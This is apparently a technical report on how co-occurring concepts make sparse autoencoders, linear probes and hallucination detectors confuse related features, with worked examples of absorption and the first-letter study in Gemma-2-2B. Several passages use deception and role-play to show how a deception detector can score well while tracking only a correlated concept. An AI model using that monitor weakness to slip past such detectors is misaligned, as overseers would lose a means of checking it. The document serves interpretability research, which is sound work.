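# How co-occurring concepts distort what interpretability tools can separate

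## Features, sparse autoencoders and co-occurrence

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A language model computes thousands of numbers for each piece of text, and much of the research looks for components within them, such as the part that stands for French, the month of December, or deception. The tools for finding these components learn from examples, so they have little basis for separating two things that nearly always appear together in those examples. Dogs and leads, for instance, tend to appear in the same photographs, and a set of transcripts collected because they contain lies may well contain a lot of role-play too.

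The resulting errors are fairly regular. The sparse autoencoder, the most widely used of these tools, may break a broad concept into narrower units (splitting), learn a general unit that stays inactive in some cases where a more specific one activates instead (absorption), or combine two concepts in one unit (merging). Recognising these errors requires knowing what the tools look for and how they look for it.

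### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector, or activation. An activation with *n* numbers is a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space. A neuron is a single coordinate in a layer's activation space.

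Some neurons stand for one thing, especially in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves of a certain orientation and to little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Most neurons in these models respond to several unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity.

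The leading alternative is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write this "linear representation hypothesis" as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where *x* is an input, *h(x)* its activation, $\rho_j(x)$ the degree to which property *j* ("is written in French", "contains a dog") is present, and $w_j$ the direction for that property. An activation is then a weighted sum of directions, one for each property present. Old findings about word vectors point the same way: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". There is also an argument from how networks work. A layer consists mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, while a property stored in some more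 tangled form would take several. The hypothesis is not the whole story, since days of the week and months of the year form circles in some models, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, count such shapes as a limit on any one-direction-per-concept account. Most tools assume it all the same.

In this report, a *concept* is a category that people use, such as "dog" or "deception". A *feature* is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something. A *latent* is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, and it may or may not match a feature. The literature often uses "feature" for all three, which makes it easy to conclude that a model has a direction for deception when the evidence shows only that a latent responds to lies.

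It is hard to say what makes a direction a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. The first is too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of them. The second is too narrow, because a model of protein folding could rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has named. Co-occurrence complicates the cat and car example, because if every photograph with a cat also contained a car, nothing in the data would identify "cat plus car" as the mixture.

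Experimenters get around this by building artificial data from directions they choose. They can then check a tool's output against those directions, which are called *true features*.

### Superposition

A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. In *superposition*, a network uses directions that overlap slightly to represent more features than it has dimensions.

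This overlap makes features interfere with each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example with five features in a plane, their directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading the activation along one feature's direction gives 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference from the other. The interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

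How much it has to put up with depends on which features arrive together, and an even smaller example from Shi and colleagues brings this out. Take a single dimension and two features, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. Each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. A decoder can read a positive number as "the first feature", a negative number as "the second" and zero as "neither". It errs only when both are present, because they cancel and the activation looks empty. With *p* at 5% that happens on one input in 400. Now suppose instead that the two features always appear together. They cancel every time, and the same arrangement is useless. (A purely linear decoder does badly in the independent case too: it accounts for half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The decoder that works is non-linear.)

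For this reason, Prieto and colleagues define features as being in superposition if each overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can still recover all of them to a stated accuracy. The second condition excludes cases where the overlap loses too much information for the features to be recovered.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition rules out reading concepts off individual neurons, and the directions that represent concepts aren't known in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is designed to learn these directions without labels. It is a small separate network that takes activations from one place in the model and learns to rebuild them from a few active parts.

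Write *h* for an activation. The encoder turns it into a longer list *z*, with one number per latent, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or active with some positive strength. The number of latents is the SAE's *width*, which is usually many times the dimension of *h*. Each latent has one row of $W_{enc}$, which determines when it activates, and one column of $W_{dec}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The columns together are the *dictionary*. Because the row and column are separate parameters, a latent may add the right direction when active and still fail to activate on inputs where it should.

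Training adjusts all of this to minimise a loss. In the classic version,

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active latents and multiplies the sum by a constant λ. Without a penalty like this, a wide dictionary could reconstruct an activation in infinitely many ways, most of them using thousands of latents. The penalty increases the loss when latents are active, so latents that contribute little to the reconstruction become inactive. The average number of latents active on one input is the SAE's *L0*.

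The penalty increases with the strength of each active latent, so as a side effect it makes active latents weaker than they should be, which is known as shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured this by freezing the decoder of a trained SAE and finding the latent strengths that best reconstructed each activation. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, these strengths were on average higher than the ones the encoder had produced.

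That work proposed a different sparsity rule, TopK. The encoder computes its values as before, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

TopK removes the penalty, so sparsity is set directly through *k*, which equals L0, instead of indirectly by tuning λ. Re-solving for the best strengths also no longer pushed them upwards. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a latent that never reaches the top *k* receives no training signal and "dies". Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in very wide SAEs without countermeasures. An extra loss term, which trains dead latents on whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct, helped reduce this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

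TopK also uses the same number of latents for a full stop as for a dense legal clause. BatchTopK avoids this by picking the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, which fixes only the average number of latents per input. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

These losses score an SAE only on how well it rebuilds activations and how few latents it uses (or how weakly it uses them), not on whether each latent matches one concept. If two features always occur together, one latent that adds both directions can replace two, which lowers the L1 penalty or frees a slot under TopK. The size of a dictionary doesn't indicate the number of features either. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in one dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet ever fired. Shi and colleagues note that the developers of a large public collection of SAEs cautioned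 that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

### Probes, ablation and steering

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can train a *linear probe*. This is a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, trained on activations from inputs that people have labelled as containing the concept or not. It amounts to a direction and a threshold. A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe limited to *k* neurons or latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose which *k* latents to use by training an ordinary probe with an L1 penalty and keeping those with the largest weights. If one latent predicts the concept about as well as fifteen do, the concept is concentrated in that latent. If the score jumps when a second latent is added, the concept is probably spread over the two.

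The usual metric for such detectors is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 0 means a completely reversed ranking.

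Probes test whether information is available in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene on the model. In *ablation*, they remove something, for instance by setting a latent to zero, and measure how the model's output changes. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction to the activation, or hold a latent at a chosen value, to see whether behaviour changes as expected. In Levine's example, the model has read "The keys on the table" and is about to produce a verb. A probe for grammatical number checks whether the activation lies on the plural side of a threshold. A steering vector for the plural makes "are" more likely relative to "is", and its direction may differ from the probe's.

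A neuron can also detect a concept without the model depending on it much. In a study by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, a single neuron could detect French text both in a model of 70 million parameters and in one of 6.9 billion. Ablating that neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in the smaller model but by only 0.2% in the larger one, which therefore barely depended on it.

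Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, starting with the weakest: (1) the activations carry some information about the feature; (2) a stated kind of decoder can read it accurately; (3) a method has identified the direction itself; (4) rebuilt activations can replace the real ones without changing the model's behaviour; (5) intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the route claimed; and (6) the whole account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Evidence for one level does not automatically support the levels above or below it. A high probe score supports the first two, but "We have isolated deception" suggests at least the third and often the fifth. The gap between evidence and claim can therefore be wide even before co-occurrence widens it.

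### Counting co-occurrence

Two concepts or features *co-occur* on an input when both are present. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, feature A fires on 200 and feature B on 50. These totals don't determine how often A and B fire together, and four cases matter.

| Case | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Correlation (φ) | Share of B inputs that also have A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 190 | 40 | 760 | 0 | 20% |
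| Positively correlated | 30 | 170 | 20 | 780 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Nested (B only within A) | 50 | 150 | 0 | 800 | 0.46 | 100% |
| Exclusive | 0 | 200 | 50 | 750 | −0.11 | 0% |

A fires on a fifth of all inputs, so if A and B were independent, A would fire on a fifth of the 50 inputs with B, which is 10. If A fires on more than 10 of them, the two are positively correlated. The extreme case of positive correlation is nesting, where the child B never appears without the parent A, as "dog" never applies without "animal". The opposite extreme is exclusion, where A and B never appear together, as a word cannot begin with both S and T.

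The correlation column holds the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables:

$$\varphi = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(A))\,P(B)\,(1-P(B))}}$$

With these totals the denominator is always about 0.087. In the nested case the numerator is 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the ratio is 0.46.

A correlation of 0.46 is the highest possible between a feature that fires on 50 inputs and one that fires on 200, and it occurs when the smaller feature is nested in the larger. *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) shows that the maximum φ depends on how common each variable is. For A at 20% and B at 5%, it is √(0.8 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.95)), or 0.46. Only two features that fire on exactly the same inputs can reach 1. The maximum falls as the child gets rarer. If B fired on just 5 inputs, all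 of them within A, φ would be 0.14, less than in the merely correlated row of the table. Screening for pairs with a correlation above, say, 0.5 will therefore miss nearly every parent with a rare child.

The last column of the table, the number of joint firings divided by the rarer feature's total firings, detects nesting better than φ does. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), a study of how SAE latents group together, lists this measure as the overlap coefficient, alongside φ and several others. It reaches 100% under nesting however rare the child feature is. But it can also falsely suggest nesting, because a feature that fires on almost everything will have a high overlap with most rare features, even unrelated ones. It therefore makes sense to compute φ as well.

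Counting how often latents fire together also requires deciding what counts as firing. Under BatchTopK, whether a latent stays active depends on the other inputs in the batch, so the same token can count as a firing in one batch and not in another. *MetaSAEs* (2026) therefore gave each latent a fixed threshold before counting joint firings. It set these thresholds on 5 million tokens so that each latent fired about as often as it had under the batch rule.

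### Two places where it does harm

Co-occurrence can lead a model to blend concepts before any interpretability tool is applied. Training does little to separate two concepts in a network if they rarely appear apart in the data. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments with artificial networks, when two features always fired together and a network had room for only one, it stored their sum along a single direction and dropped the difference. Training can also place related features near each other. When Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, the direction for "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". A tool that finds one blended direction in such a case may be describing the network correctly.

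Co-occurrence can also cause problems in the tool itself. Chanin and colleagues gave an SAE with exactly four latents a deliberately easy task, with four true features on perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered every one. They then changed only one thing, letting one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did, still on 5% of inputs. The SAE no longer recovered that pair, even though the correlation between the two was only about 0.40. The data had no superposition and the SAE had enough latents, so the failure came from the training objective. Mathematicians have proved that dictionary learning finds the right directions, up to relabelling and rescaling, if few features are active at a time and their combinations are varied enough. Levine points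 out that activations in real networks break the condition on combinations because their features co-occur.

The two kinds of damage can look the same. *The Geometry of Concepts* found that latents with similar decoder directions also tend to fire together, more so in layer 12 of the model than in layer 0. This could be because the model stores co-occurring concepts close together, or because the SAE mixed a bit of each into the other. Shi and colleagues add that researchers can call a blended latent an error only after they specify whether it was supposed to recover the concepts on their list or the features of the model.

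Labels do not remove the problem. A detector that responds perfectly to A and to nothing else can still score well as a detector of B. On the 1,000 inputs above, its AUROC for B is 0.50 (chance level) when A and B are independent, 0.71 when they are positively correlated, and 0.92 when B is nested within A. Many people would accept a detector with a score of 0.92, although three out of four of its alarms are false and it contains no information about what separates B from the rest of A. If A is "role-play" and B is "deception", anyone who relies on a latent or probe with a good score needs a way to tell whether it tracks deception or only concepts that usually occur with it.

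## Checking whether the model itself keeps two concepts apart

If role-play and deception produce the same activations in a model, no probe or sparse autoencoder can separate them. So it makes sense to check whether the model distinguishes two concepts before blaming a tool for mixing them. The statistics of the training text give some idea of which concepts the model may fail to distinguish.

### Pointwise mutual information

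Language researchers usually measure how strongly two words go together by their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(A,B) = \log \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The fraction compares how often A and B occur together with how often they would if they were independent. In the previous section's example, A occurs in 200 of the 1,000 inputs and B in 50, so they would be expected to occur together in 10 inputs if they were independent. If they do occur together in 10, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. If they occur together in 30, the PMI is log 3, or 1.10 with natural logarithms. If B occurs only with A, they occur together in 50, and the PMI is log 5, or 1.61. If they never occur together, the PMI is minus infinity.

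Unlike the correlation φ, PMI doesn't shrink when a nested child gets rarer. With B on just 5 inputs, all of them within A, the ratio is still 5. But PMI exaggerates chance co-occurrences of rare words. Two words that each occur only once in 1,000 inputs, by chance in the same input, have a PMI of 6.9.

### Why word embeddings follow co-occurrence

Word-embedding models such as word2vec and GloVe, which came before today's language models, give each word a vector learned only from how often words appear near each other. Training in effect adjusts the vectors until the inner product of any two is close to the PMI of their words. This amounts to factorising a table of the PMI of every pair of words, or approximating it as a product of two much smaller tables. For 25,000 words the table has 625 million cells, and vectors of 1,000 numbers cannot reproduce them all. The best approximation keeps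 the table's strongest patterns (its leading eigenvectors) and drops the weaker ones.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that word2vec-like models learn almost exactly this. The proof replaces PMI with a similar quantity that stays finite. If *r* is the ratio inside PMI's logarithm, the cell holds 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), which is 1.00 for a ratio of 3, 1.33 for 5, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs.

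Two words with identical rows therefore get identical vectors. "Salt" and "pepper" have different vectors mainly because other words, such as "sea" and "chilli", occur more with one than with the other. How often "salt" and "pepper" occur together matters much less. If their rows differ only slightly, the difference is a weak pattern that a short vector may not preserve.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case in which every distinction is preserved. In the paper's model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and masculine or feminine, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the symmetric version, an attribute of strength *s* multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + *s* if they agree on it and by 1 − *s* if they differ. If royalty has strength 0.5 and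 gender 0.2, "king" and "queen" co-occur 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as they would if words occurred independently, and "king" and "woman" 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as often.

Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so each attribute adds a separate term to the PMI table and gets its own direction in the embedding. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" then equals "queen" exactly. The weight of an attribute's pattern is proportional to ½ log((1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*)), which is 0.55 for royalty and 0.20 for gender, so an embedding with too few dimensions would lose gender first.

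The result held up in simulations with 12 attributes. Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the possible words and added noise, and analogies still came out right nearly every time once the embedding had 12 dimensions. But removing words at random leaves the attributes uncorrelated. If every remaining royal word were masculine and every other word feminine, the two attributes would have the same pattern. The table would then contain only their combined effect, so no embedding built from it could separate them. Korchinski and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out hierarchies, so we can learn little from it about nested concepts such as "dog" and "animal".

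Other concepts lie on a continuum. In English Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, so January appears with February about as often as June appears with July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. In a table of how often each pair of months occurs together, it makes each month's row a copy of the previous month's row, shifted by one place. The strongest patterns in such a table are sine and cosine waves over the year, and using one of each as coordinates places the months on a circle. The same mathematics predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years, and numerical calculations for US states give patterns that vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found close matches to these patterns in word embeddings and inside large language models.

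They then blanked out every cell for a pair of months and recomputed the embedding. With 1,000 dimensions and 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). The inner products even came close to the original values of the blanked cells. This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" co-occurs with "December" and "beach" with "August", so the time of year affects a large part of the table, and blanking 144 cells barely disturbs the pattern. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Similarly, Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies still worked after they removed the co-occurrences of all word pairs with the relation being tested, such as "king" and "queen".

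Removing the examples where two concepts occur together from a dataset may therefore not undo their association, because everything else that occurs with them remains. The theory covers only word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, whereas a language model represents a word differently depending on context.

### Correlated features in small networks

A network layer has similarly limited room. Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 using small networks that compressed artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructed them. Features in a correlated pair always appeared together, though their strengths varied independently. In an anti-correlated pair, only one feature could be present at a time.

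The networks gave the two features in each correlated pair perpendicular directions when they had to represent two such pairs in two dimensions. This makes sense because features interfere when they are present together. A larger network, with two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, also gave the features within each group nearly perpendicular directions. Co-occurrence can therefore lead a network to represent features in more distinct directions when it has enough dimensions.

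Two dimensions did not have enough room for three pairs, so the members of each pair ended up side by side. When the features were present in up to about 5% of inputs, all three pairs kept two directions each. Between 5% and 15%, one pair collapsed onto a single direction for the sum of its features, and from about 25% all three did. Anti-correlated features pointed in opposite directions along one line, so a high reading for one was a negative reading for the other.

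Real text has correlations among many words at once, and Prieto and colleagues found that these can make overlap between features helpful in their network for Wikipedia passages, which had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost nothing of it. In real passages it recovered more than half of the variance, and the other words improved the result in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The network rebuilt the word largely from words that usually appear with it, and a negative bias suppressed false positives when those words appeared without it. In such a network, a probe trained on ordinary passages could easily seem to detect "Beatles" but fail on a sentence that mentions the band without its members.

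However, overlapping directions do not always mean lost information. In one of these networks, no two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder accounted for 98% of the variance in the months (R² = 0.98). A high cosine similarity between two directions is therefore poor evidence that a model has fused the two concepts.

A larger layer doesn't guarantee separation either. Prieto and colleagues found that related words clustered tightly in a network with 200 dimensions and less tightly in one with 800, but the clusters returned when they added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The penalty favors clustering because sharing a few broad patterns takes less total weight than giving every word its own direction. Some orderly arrangements also don't come from co-occurrence. A network that learned the relative positions of US cities contained a map of them because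 the task required their coordinates, even though each pair of cities appeared only once in the data.

### Entity co-occurrence and hallucination detection

Strong associations in the training data can also make it hard to tell a fact the model has learned from a plausible guess. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem through hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers.

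The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of 10,000 of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise it was random. The detectors had to distinguish answers about people in the training data from answers about strangers, who were created by changing a known person's middle name. Some methods did well at ρ = 0, but every method tested, including a linear probe on the model's activations, did much worse as ρ approached 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, a guess from the surname is right for at least nine in ten of the known people, so "the model has learned this fact" and "the surname suggests this answer" are true of nearly the same cases.

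Wang and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about strangers. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer of these questions and more of the questions they should have been able to answer. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

Nobody can set ρ in an existing language model, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of association from Wikipedia. They asked each model questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ten times each and took the most common answer to each question. They divided the number of articles that mention both the entities in the question and those in that answer by the number that mention either. They sorted the questions into five buckets, from T1 (most overlap) to T5 (least).

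On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, five detection methods, again including linear probes, got steadily worse from T5 to T1, where most were barely better than chance. Meanwhile, the models' own confidence ratings and the agreement among their ten answers went up. One model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, and it answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one.

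The buckets alone do not establish that co-occurrence caused the decline, since questions with high overlap may differ from the rest in other ways. The experiment with invented people is better evidence, because only ρ changed. Neither experiment proves that the models had no internal difference between recall and association. The probes may have missed such a difference because their training data rarely contained cases where one occurred without the other.

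### A procedure for testing a pair of concepts

The obvious remedy is to collect such cases. Deception and role-play combine into four groups: lies told in character, lies told outside any role, honest answers in character, and honest answers outside any role. Including equal numbers of each removes the correlation. A detector that responds only to role-play then has an AUROC of 0.5 for deception, compared with 0.92 in the nested example of the previous section.

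The groups with exactly one of the two concepts matter most. If a network keeps only the sum of two equally strong features, its reading is the same whichever one is present alone. A probe that tells these groups apart has therefore found a difference that the sum would lose. When one concept is nested in the other, one of these groups is empty. Every dog is an animal, for example, so the test is whether a probe can tell dogs from other animals. In either case, the test inputs should come from topics and sources that were not in the probe's training data, because otherwise the probe may separate the groups by style.

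Probes are worth training at several layers. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the months formed a better circle in the later layers of a language model. If linear probes fail, the next step is a non-linear probe, which may still read features that lie in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example in the previous section.

The next step is to intervene on the probe's direction and measure behaviour separately for each concept, here by checking whether the answer is false and whether it is in character. One can add the direction to inputs with neither concept and remove it from inputs with both, using a random direction of the same size as a control.

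Overlap between the two concepts' directions complicates the result. Suppose A has the direction (1, 0) and B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads A and ignores B must be perpendicular to B, so it points along (0.8, −0.6), which is not A's own direction. Removing the probe's direction from an activation that contains only B changes nothing. Removing A's own direction from the same activation cuts the reading along B's direction from 1 to 0.64, even though the two concepts are perfectly separable.

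| Probe on new inputs | Intervention | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe separates A from B | Changes only A's behaviour | The model keeps the two apart at this layer, and the direction affects behaviour | Whether this is the model's own direction for A, and whether an SAE has a latent for it |
| Linear probe separates A from B | Changes both behaviours | The activations contain the difference | Whether the direction includes some of B, or A normally leads to B's behaviour |
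| Linear probe separates A from B | Changes neither | The activations contain the difference | Whether the model uses it, perhaps through another direction, or the change was too small |
| Only a non-linear probe succeeds | No single direction to test | The information is there in a less accessible form | Whether the model uses it |
| All probes fail | No direction to test | Fusion at this layer is possible | Whether more data, another layer, another token or another decoder would reveal a difference |

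Failed probes alone cannot establish fusion. Fusion is clear-cut when two different combinations of features give the same activation, as when the opposite features in that one-dimensional example cancel. Shi and colleagues point out that the same can happen with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A ReLU decoder recovers any one of them perfectly when it is present alone, but no decoder can distinguish all three at equal strength from an empty input. In a real model, where nobody knows the features in advance, failed probes justify at most a claim about the layers, inputs and kinds of decoder tried.

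## Recognising absorption and splitting

A sparse autoencoder can fail to give two concepts their own latents even when the model represents them separately, according to a probe on the same activations. When one concept is nested in the other, this failure is usually absorption, as can be shown with simple arithmetic on the training loss.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a parent feature *p* and a child feature *c* have perpendicular directions of length 1, and *c* is present only when *p* is. For instance, *p* could be "starts with S" and *c* could be the word "short". The SAE must reconstruct two kinds of activation, *p* alone and *p* + *c*.

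With one latent per feature, reconstructing *p* + *c* takes two latents at strength 1, so the L1 penalty on that input is 2λ. But the second latent could instead point along *p* + *c*. Training normally keeps every decoder column at length 1, because otherwise an SAE could lower the penalty by lengthening its columns and weakening its latents. The second latent's column would therefore be (*p* + *c*)/√2, and at strength √2 it would reconstruct the input equally well on its own. This lowers the L1 penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ and the number of active latents from two to one.

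If *c* is present on 5% of inputs, the average reduction in loss is 0.05 × (2 − √2) × λ, or about 0.029λ per input. This is small, but the reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so nothing in the loss offsets it.

The arrangement works only if the parent's latent is inactive on *p* + *c*. Otherwise the reconstruction would contain *p* twice. These weights achieve it:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column | Strength on *p* | Strength on *p* + *c* |
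|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | *p* − *c* | *p* | 1 | 0 |
| Child's latent | √2 *c* | (*p* + *c*)/√2 | 0 | √2 |

The parent latent's encoder direction is *p* minus *c*, but its decoder direction is still *p*. The decoder column therefore looks like a clean direction for the parent, and every input that activates the latent does contain the parent. The fault is visible only in inputs that contain the parent but don't activate the latent.

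Training can reach this arrangement gradually. Chanin and colleagues considered a family of SAEs in which the parent's encoder row is *p* − δ*c* and the child's decoder column points along *c* + δ*p*, with δ running from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect at every δ. In their proof the L1 cost of a joint input falls from 2 to 1, because they let the decoder column grow longer than 1. With columns of length 1 the cost is

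$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 to 1.41. It falls all the way, so gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, has a downhill path from separate latents to absorption.

Absorption also hides the co-occurrence that caused it. In the earlier nesting example, B was present on 50 of A's 200 inputs, and the two concepts had a correlation of 0.46 and an overlap of 100%. After absorption, A's latent fires only on the other 150 inputs and B's latent on its 50, so the latents have a correlation of −0.10 and no overlap. Anyone who looks for nested concepts by counting how often latents fire together would conclude that A and B exclude each other.

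### Absorption in artificial data

In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, the SAE with four latents that failed on a nested pair had learned this solution. The parent's latent fired only when the parent was present without the child, and the child's latent added both directions. The parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so the parent's latent had a *precision* of 100% (every firing was correct) but a *recall* of 80% (it fired on four out of five inputs with the parent). The latents for the two independent features were unaffected.

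When the parent's strength varied from input to input, its latent still fired weakly on some inputs containing both features, which Chanin and colleagues call *partial absorption*. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. When the parent's strength was 0.90, its latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was inactive. These values fit the formula above with δ at about 0.78, since √(1 + 0.78²) is 1.27 and 1 − 0.78 is 0.22. An absorbing latent adds *p* and *c* in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent must supply the rest when an input contains more *p* than that ratio provides.

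Absorption can also occur when nesting is not strict. In another run, 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent, and the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty too. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents per input showed it on a nested pair in data with 12 features.

### A latent for S that misses "short"

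To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues picked a concept with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word's token. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the same model, for the latent whose encoder row was most similar to each probe.

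Most letters had one or two obvious candidate latents, but no SAE did as well as the probes. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

Latent 6510, in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, was a good detector of words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could output its first letter. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead.

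The decoder column of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation experiment to test whether the model used that component. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. So the latent's influence on spelling came almost entirely from its "starts with S" component.

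### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a metric, which they compute for each letter as follows.

1. Find the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding a latent as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive, up to 200 per letter.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on each of these words. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0.
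4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

They set the thresholds by inspecting cases, and expected a fairly wide range of values to give similar results (for example, 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect). The metric probably undercounts, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where two or more latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it will produce its answer, and ablating anything at the word has little effect.

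A looser version drops the ablation. It asks how much of the probe's reading comes from one latent:

$$\frac{z_i\,(d_i \cdot q)}{h \cdot q}$$

Here *q* is the probe's direction, *h* the activation, and $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the latent's strength and decoder column. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, extended the metric to work at every layer and catch partial and shared absorption. The extended metric doesn't use ablation, so a high score no longer establishes that the model uses what the absorbing latent adds. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the test to families of concepts as well as to letters, which matters because spelling is an unusual thing for a model to represent.

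Even the probe may be unnecessary when labels are available. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also studied first letters in Gemma-2-2B in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They counted a token as absorbed if none of the letter's main latents fired on it but some narrower latent did. A latent counted as narrower if at least half of the tokens that activate it start with that letter. Across their TopK SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with a probe-based rate.

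### How common absorption is

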